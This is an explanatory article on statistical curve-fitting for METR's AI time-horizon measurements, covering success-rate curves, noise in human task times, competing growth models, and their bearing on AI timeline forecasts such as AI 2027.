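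A value of k below 1 can arise even if an AI doesn't get more reliable as it works. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, in which case averaging across tasks would slow the decline in success, as it does for repeated attempts. For example, suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half four hours. The overall 50% horizon is 1.9 hours. At 8 hours, success is 13%, compared with 5% for a single exponential with the same 50% horizon. METR's fits use only whether each attempt passed, so they cannot distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that really falls during a task.

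### Eleven alternatives to METR's curve

In March 2026, METR published Alexander Barry's comparison of its standard curve with eleven alternatives. The alternatives included the Weibull, a logistic capped at 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes on trivial tasks, a curve with much thicker tails, a logistic with one slope shared by all AIs, and local averages that assume no equation. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the task suite and its estimate depended most on the choice of curve.

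For that model, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one. At 50%, the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method, since resampling the tasks often moves the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had scored high on five research-engineering tasks.

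Barry also cross-validated the curves, hiding one of the suite's roughly 80 families of similar tasks at a time. The logistic version with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, probably because one AI's results are too noisy to estimate its own slope reliably. The Weibull, most of the other logistic versions and one of the local averages did about equally well.

The shared slope gives every AI the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons, so it can't reveal an AI that is unusually reliable for its strength. As with ordinary cross-validation, the test is good evidence about success rates within the suite but weak evidence about 99% horizons or 100-hour tasks.

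### How a failed one-minute task changes a 12-hour estimate

Barry found that failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated 50% horizon of a strong AI. Barry changed every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the standard curve. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

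The cause is the fitting method, maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Two logistic curves can both give 66% success at 4 hours, one with β = 0.6 and the other with β = 0.9. On one-minute tasks, the shallower curve (β = 0.6) gives a failure rate of about 2%, and the steeper one only 0.4%, so a few careless slips on such tasks favour the shallower curve. But that curve doesn't fall to 50% until 12 hours, while the steeper one does so at a little over 8.

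Results on long tasks would normally correct this. But for an AI that succeeds on tasks nearly as long as the longest in the suite, there are too few such results, so the slope on short tasks largely determines the estimate for long ones. For weaker AIs, changing the short tasks made no substantial difference.

In the same month, METR corrected a mistake that worked in a similar way. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

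### Errors in the human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs.

Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extending that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the standard logistic estimate fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The shared-slope estimate fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, and the Weibull estimate by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes. Some of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from noise in the task lengths. But the correction is itself a shaky extrapolation, because adding as much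 noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Other corrections raise the estimates. METR uses only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, so it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

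### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. (The log-odds are ln(p/(1-p)), which is 0 at 50%.) In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and replaced the logarithm of task length with a monotone spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can never turn downwards:

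ln(p/(1-p)) = α - β·f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability α, but all share the slope β and the spline f, which converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in this suite is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

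Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves with METR's shared-slope logistic, using five-fold cross-validation that kept each task family in a single fold. Both the spline and a fuller version that gives each task its own hidden difficulty did better than the logistic on all 12 combinations of four scores and three task weightings. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI, which did not beat the shared-slope logistic. Sharing one spline lets every AI's results help determine its shape.

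Most of the gain comes from mid-strength AIs, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the spline and the logistic nearly coincide. So the flat stretch affects the interpretation of past progress more than the latest estimates, and it helps little in choosing a curve for current models.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities α from their fuller version, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, which is closer than that version's own time horizons do. METR's figures may therefore work better as a general score of ability on these tasks than as lengths of time.

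### Typical and marginal success

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length.

The two agree at 50% if difficulty is spread evenly around the average, because the easy tasks then raise the success rate as much as the hard ones lower it. At higher success rates, the easy tasks can raise the average only a little, while the hard ones still lower it.

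Suppose an AI has a 12-hour horizon at 50% and, on tasks of average difficulty, a steep logistic curve with β = 2. Suppose also that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task four times as long. The 80% horizon is then 6 hours for tasks of average difficulty, but about 3 hours for the suite as a whole. The 99% horizons are 72 minutes and about 15 minutes. A shallow curve for the whole suite can therefore result from averaging much steeper curves, each for tasks of equal difficulty.

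METR fits its curve to all tasks together, which gives something close to the marginal horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian define time horizons the same way. The marginal horizon is the relevant figure for someone who gives an AI a random task of a given length. Someone who has seen the AI do a particular kind of task knows more than the length, and the marginal horizon could be much too low or too high for that kind of task.

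METR's results show much of this spread. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the AIs, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and succeeded at the fitted rates. Repeating an attempt therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests.

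### Measurements that would separate the curves

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimated that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. The 95% upper bound on Opus 4.6's time horizon was 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Even the 50% horizon is an extrapolation when it exceeds the length of the longest tasks.

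Longer tasks would separate the curves quickly. In the 12-hour example, 50 tasks of 120 hours would produce about 10 successes under the logistic, 3 under the Weibull and none under a constant failure rate. But having one person complete each task once would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, so a low score could mean either that success decays exponentially or that the new tasks are unusually hard for their length. Testing AIs of different strengths on the same tasks would help, because a jump in difficulty should affect all of them.

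METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of these longer tasks are estimates, which tend to be less accurate than timings.

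Very short tasks are quicker to time, but measuring high reliability requires many of them. Kwa thinks a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. In the example, one attempt at each of 300 ten-minute tasks would produce about 3 failures under a constant failure rate, 16 under the Weibull and 21 under the logistic. That would clearly distinguish the constant rate from the other two, but chance variation of about 4 failures would often make it hard to tell the Weibull from the logistic. Three broken tasks would produce as many failures as the constant rate predicts in total.

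Recording where each failed attempt first went wrong would test Ord's mechanism more directly than pass rates can. If an AI's failure rate declines as it works, fatal mistakes should cluster early in each long task, even among tasks of equal difficulty. If the rate only appears to decline because easy and hard tasks are mixed, it should stay level among tasks of equal difficulty.

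## How the length of tasks AI can do grows over time

METR's best-known chart plots the 50% time horizons of leading AIs against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a bend in the trend means the doubling time has changed. Choosing a curve is harder here than for a scaling ladder, because researchers can train another model of a given size but can't add new releases to past years. METR's original dataset has only 15 AIs that were state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

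### One exponential or two

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up. METR also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and reported that the exponential fitted much better than either.

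In January 2026, METR recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks. An exponential fitted to all the models from 2019 to 2025 doubles every 196 days (3.6-fold growth a year), while one fitted only to models since 2023 doubles every 131 days (6.9-fold). Using both amounts to a piecewise fit with a break in 2023. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Starting from that estimate, the slower exponential reaches a working month (about 167 hours) in early 2028 and the faster one in mid-2027.

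The estimated doubling time depends a lot on where the fit starts. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and three months for 2025 alone.

A trend line fitted to a short period relies on few AIs, so its slope is uncertain. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days, six AIs come out evenly over a year, and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.5. A line fitted to those six points could easily give a doubling time from about 90 to 260 days. With 18 AIs over three years, the range narrows to about 120 to 150 days. The speed-up since 2023 is therefore better established than any further speed-up within 2025.

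Part of the bend may also come from measuring ability by task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AIs. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in February 2025, so the leading AIs passed through most of this range in those two years. Some of the growth in that period probably took less improvement than it appears to on the chart. This can't explain fast growth beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost in step with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their fits don't use release dates.

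### The same break in other measures

If the change since 2023 came only from METR's tasks, other measures of AI capability shouldn't show it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning puzzles, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

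Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They ranged from a single straight line, through lines with a break and various accelerating curves, to a hyperbola. The test was a held-out one that moved forward in time:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to some date.
2. Forecast the scores of later models, with the next six months as the main test.
3. Add one more model to the fit and repeat.

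On three of the four measures, two straight lines forecast best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their scores started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

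WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

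This held-out test is better evidence than a close fit, but it has two limits. All the forecasts share one historical event, the arrival of reasoning models, and nobody could have drawn the second line before that event. Also, none of the eight curves levels off, so the test compares steady growth with faster growth and can't show whether growth will reach a ceiling.

### Four paths with nearly equal scores

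A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 estimated the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together, and tried four paths for ability over time. On a linear path, the horizon grows exponentially. On a quadratic path, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The power-law path could bend either way, but when fitted to the data it gave slightly faster than exponential growth. On the saturating path, ability levels off.

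All four paths fit METR's results through GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well. Their Brier scores were all 0.067, and their leave-one-out cross-validation scores, which are sums of log-probabilities, differed by at most about 6 points. But in their forecasts, the linear, quadratic and power-law paths all eventually reach month-long tasks, while the saturating path almost never does.

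The near-tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score depends little on the path. Each AI in the model has its own ability, which can lie above or below the trend. When the fit leaves out one result, the AI's other results probably determine its ability closely enough to predict the missing one, whichever path the analyst chose. A harder test would leave out all the results of the newest AIs, as Epoch AI did.

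METR staff objected that the reanalysis had dropped the older models, for which METR has data back to GPT-2. The staff member who replied expected the linear path and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four paths to the combined data. The gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points, so adding the older models did not help distinguish the paths.

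The author also noted a kink around the start of the newer data that a single smooth curve fits poorly, but did not try a curve with a break. The four curves may therefore fit the longer record about equally well partly because they all miss this kink. As with any saturating curve, the early points also provide little information about the ceiling.

### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

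Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 leading AIs. The curve's midpoint, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. METR had said that a logistic fit would put this point far in the future.

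The logistic fitted far better than METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. But squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight, because their horizons are the longest.

| AI | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
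| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 151 minutes | 196 | 0.01 |

When squared error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts twelve times as much as a factor-of-two miss on GPT-4, but in logarithms the GPT-4 miss counts about fifty times as much as the GPT-5 miss. METR fits logarithms, which suits these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. METR's exponential was fitted to minimize squared error in logarithms, so scoring it in minutes put it at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable for this reason.

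A rough reconstruction shows that the old models had little effect on the fit. It uses a logistic curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes, passing through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. The curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 11 seconds instead of 4 minutes, but this adds less than 15 to a total squared error of about 410.

The ceiling of 200 minutes follows from the curve's height at its midpoint, 6 June 2025, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice that height. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the height at the midpoint must be about 100 minutes. Given the total squared error, the curve can miss any one model by at most about 20 minutes. That puts the height at the midpoint between roughly 70 and 130 minutes and the ceiling between about 2.4 and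 4.3 hours.

Later models went well past that. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. That one noisy measurement might not have been decisive, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. Although its 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, even the lower end is above the highest ceiling the fit allows. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which could shift the figures somewhat, but probably not enough to close a gap of more than threefold.

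The logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025 is wrong. Ge and colleagues had presented it to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Logistic curves with higher ceilings remain possible. METR says it does not fit one because there is no sign of slowing growth in the data and because early points barely constrain the ceiling. The second reason is better, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would fit as well as the exponential.

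The absence of a slowdown puts a lower limit on the ceiling. By the time a logistic reaches a quarter of its ceiling, its growth rate has dropped by a quarter. If measurements rule out a slowdown larger than that, the ceiling must be at least four times the current horizon. For an AI with a horizon of 40 hours, this excludes only ceilings below about one working month.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

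Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which ordinary language-model ability and reasoning ability improve separately:

horizon = γ₁·b(t)·(1 + γ₂·r(t))

The logistic curves b(t), for the base model, and r(t), for reasoning, both rise from 0 to 1. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for b(t) and 6 June 2026 for r(t). In this model, base models had already begun to level off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing.

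They support the idea with a theorem about several logistic curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially until the first midpoint, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally plateaus. This explains how separate technologies, each with a limit, could look like one long exponential, but not why growth has sped up since 2023. The logarithm of a logistic curve only bends downwards, so a product of them can't get steeper on METR's chart. The fitted equation can, because of the 1 inside the brackets and because reasoning switches on partway through.

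Opus 4.6's 12-hour result refuted the first model but can't refute this one in the same way. This model's second midpoint was still four months away in February 2026, so its ceiling depended on growth that had not happened yet. The exponential version of the same model had a much larger error, 2,875 compared with 204, but both errors are again measured in minutes, on the points used for the fit.

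Data from after June 2026 would provide a better test. By then b(t) should be close to its limit, and r(t) is at half its final height, so the horizon can never rise above about twice its value on 6 June 2026. If horizons instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 2.9 times that value by 20 November. A clear result would require measuring two AIs on the same long tasks, one from about June and one from November or later. METR's older suite couldn't provide the June measurement, because it was already unreliable above 16 hours in May.

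### The November 2026 update

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the chart using the new, longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main results are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the task length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

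This allows a rough held-out test of the curves people drew at the start of the year. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours, and extends each trend by one year.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic with midpoint in June 2025 | At most about 4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 18 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 35 hours |
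| Doubling every 3.6 months | 50 hours |

A work week of about 40 hours fits the two faster exponentials best. The 131-day line is a forecast, but the 3.6-month line isn't really one, because METR estimated its slope with the new models included. If the five-hour starting point were too low by a factor of two, the slowest exponential would give 36 hours and couldn't be ruled out. The work-week figure is also rounded, and many of the new tasks have estimated rather than timed lengths. The update is good evidence that growth didn't stop in 2025 and moderate evidence that it stayed faster than the trend since 2019.

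*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that relied mostly on the slower trend. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the figure in case growth had sped up. About a month later, Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

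If the 40-hour work-week figure is about right, the first forecast was too low and the second may be too high. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the reported pace. The first forecast was too low because it gave too much weight to the years before 2023. The second followed a single jump in a measurement whose confidence interval spanned a factor of twelve.

Another forecast was too low by a wider margin. It covered the time horizon for tasks that an AI must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Based on data from 2019 to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post by the same authors, put Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough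 because Astra nearly saturates the tasks, but even the low end is ahead of the forecast.

### What errors in the human times can change

All of these curves depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis, accounting for the uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%.

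The slope is more stable than the height of the line because the axis is logarithmic. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, and the whole line shifts up without changing its slope. Only an error whose percentage size varies with task length can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asks METR for the data to test it. For example, the recorded times might be right for one-minute tasks but half of what a typical professional would need for 16-hour tasks. The range recorded as one minute to 16 hours would then span almost 11 doublings instead of almost 10, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter. The known tendency to overestimate the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect. To explain the difference between 196 and 131 days, an error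 of this kind would have to change much more sharply with task length than in this example.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

A stable slope on METR's tasks could still be a poor guide to growth on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues this using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI on 1 September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

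The benchmark figures in this comparison come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons, not from METR's measurements, so the ratios include any error in that conversion. But METR's own work also points to a large gap. METR says that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

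The November update reported similar results. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

As critics noted in reply to Naam, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that an AI can't do at any length. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible as stated. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must succeed on 94% of the rest. On the shallow logistic curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 (β = 0.6), the 94% horizon is a tenth as long as the 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap, but not all of a 33-fold one.

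The shape of the trend depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the gap is growing. If the horizon on company work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, it would follow the same exponential about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, with different horizons, which is consistent with a constant gap. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026.

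That is the part of Naam's case that would change the curve, and the evidence for it is still limited. Four months is only slightly more than one doubling at the reported pace. Employees also choose which tasks to give an AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves, which would slow the measured growth even if ability rose steadily. Repeating a fixed set of internal tasks with each new model would avoid this problem.

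### Why growth could slow

Past growth may have had causes that can't continue. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it started as a small share of their compute. Once that share is sizeable, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. It also argues that compute can't keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2030, when doing so would cost trillions of dollars.

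This mechanism predicts a piecewise fit with another break, after which growth returns to the old rate. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. The S-curves that Ge and colleagues describe lead to a plateau unless a new technology takes over from reasoning. In both accounts, the faster growth had a temporary cause, but the horizons they predict for 2030 are very different.

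The November update comes too early to rule out a slowdown that began in mid-2026. Suppose the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7 months in June. By November, the horizon would be only a factor of 1.6 below the old trend, and choosing a different sample of tasks can move a horizon by more than that. After a full year, the gap would be threefold and much easier to detect.

### Why growth could speed up

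AI could also speed up the research that produces the next AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

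The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic calculates for its own models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast as before, but that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgement. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

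dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that the same points also fit quite well with a one-off jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. The choice of explanation affects extrapolation because a jump from a larger model happens once, while faster research could continue to compound.

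Published time horizons don't show a twofold speed-up so far. Horizons doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025, so twice that pace would mean doubling every two months. A horizon of five hours in November 2025 would then grow to about 320 hours a year later, rather than a work week. The two measures aren't equivalent, since METR's assessment concerns one company and includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Still, if research at Anthropic has sped up that much, most of the effect doesn't yet show in this chart.

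Time horizons could also rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra points out that long projects usually break down into shorter ones. Few jobs are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a one-hour task. If some AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks and others could divide up the work, together they might make progress on projects of any length. The horizon would then follow something like a hyperbola, even if the underlying ability rose smoothly. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

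Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when AI-driven research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In this model, A is the level of AI technology and g is its growth rate. The growth rate eventually changes with A as follows:

d ln g / d ln A = β·(R - 1)

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. R is the smaller of two returns to research. The efficiency return is how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when total past research doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the limit set by tasks that only people can do. If R is above 1, progress keeps speeding up and the model reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is below 1, growth slows below an exponential. A steady exponential requires R to be exactly 1.

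That last result gives a reason to doubt that the straight line on METR's chart will last if AI comes to do most of the research. The past trend is consistent with that result, because companies were adding chips and researchers throughout, which can sustain exponential growth even when R is below 1.

Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The capability estimate uses METR's horizon trend as an input, so it isn't independent evidence of that trend's shape. The efficiency estimate comes from other data, mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls. In the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, progress never kept accelerating, while in the fifth where it improved fastest, progress kept accelerating in 85%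 of them. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and narrowing that range would help more in predicting which way the curve will bend than adding a few points to METR's chart.

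## Safety decisions that depend on the choice of curve

People use the growth of time horizons mostly to estimate when AI could take over AI research, and so how long companies and governments have to prepare. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known estimate of this kind in its scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario describes an AI that outperforms the best programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster than exponentially.

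### One constant in the AI 2027 timelines model

One of the two forecasting methods behind the scenario extends METR's trend until AI can handle projects long enough to count as a superhuman coder. If every doubling takes the same time T, the horizon is

H(t) = H₀·2^(t/T)

In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If f is the ratio between one doubling's length and the last one's (0.9 in this case), the first n doublings take T·(1 - f^n)/(1 - f) in total. Solving for the horizon gives

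H(t) = H₀·(1 - (1 - f)·t/T)^(ln 2/ln f)

When f is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the outer bracket reaches zero, at t = T/(1 - f). With f = 0.9, this takes ten times as long as the first doubling. As f approaches 1, the curve becomes the ordinary exponential.

The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of four months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Infinite after |
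|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 125 hours | 5,000 hours | 40 months |
| 5% shorter | 108 hours | 1,500 hours | 80 months |
| Same length | 96 hours | 770 hours | Never |
| 10% longer | 81 hours | 370 hours | Never |

After one year, the highest and lowest predicted horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the twofold difference that a different sample of tasks can produce. After two years, they differ by a factor of 14, and the fastest curve predicts that AI can do projects that take a person two and a half years. Someone who waits for more horizon data to show which curve is right may therefore find out too late to use the answer.

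In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to the faster curve in particular, partly because it reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. This follows from the equation, in which the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H₀. With f = 0.9 and a first doubling of four months, even an AI with a 12-second horizon would reach month-long tasks in 32 months, compared with 13 months for one that starts at 12 hours.

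Another complaint was that the curve fits past data poorly. A rough check is to run the table's curves backwards from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to GPT-2, which came out seven years earlier with a horizon of about two seconds. That growth would have taken almost 12 years if each doubling time were 10% shorter than the last, a little over seven years if each were 5% shorter, and less than five years if every doubling took four months. The history therefore counts against a 10% speed-up throughout, but not against a milder one, and a piecewise exponential with a break in 2023 can also match it.

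The case for the faster curve is partly conceptual. An AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does. This is a reasonable argument that growth must eventually be faster than exponential, but it doesn't establish when that starts or how large the effect is, and the forecast depends on both. In the original forecast, one author put the probability of faster-than-exponential growth at 45%, before counting any help from AI in doing the research.

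titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors answer that the future of AI is less well understood than the things physicists model, and that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare even though nobody expects them to predict the course of a war. That is a good defence of building the model. It is a weaker defence of any particular date that comes out of it, since the date inherits the 45%.

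The group's later AI Futures Model has the same sensitivity. One of its 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and does not give time horizons a central role.

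AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes their revisions as gradual, contrary to some news reports. Readers who judge the uncertainty by how much the medians move will underestimate it, because the early 2026 revision was about a year and a half, while changing a single parameter shifts the forecast by about 21 years.

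### Comparing slopes before and after a break

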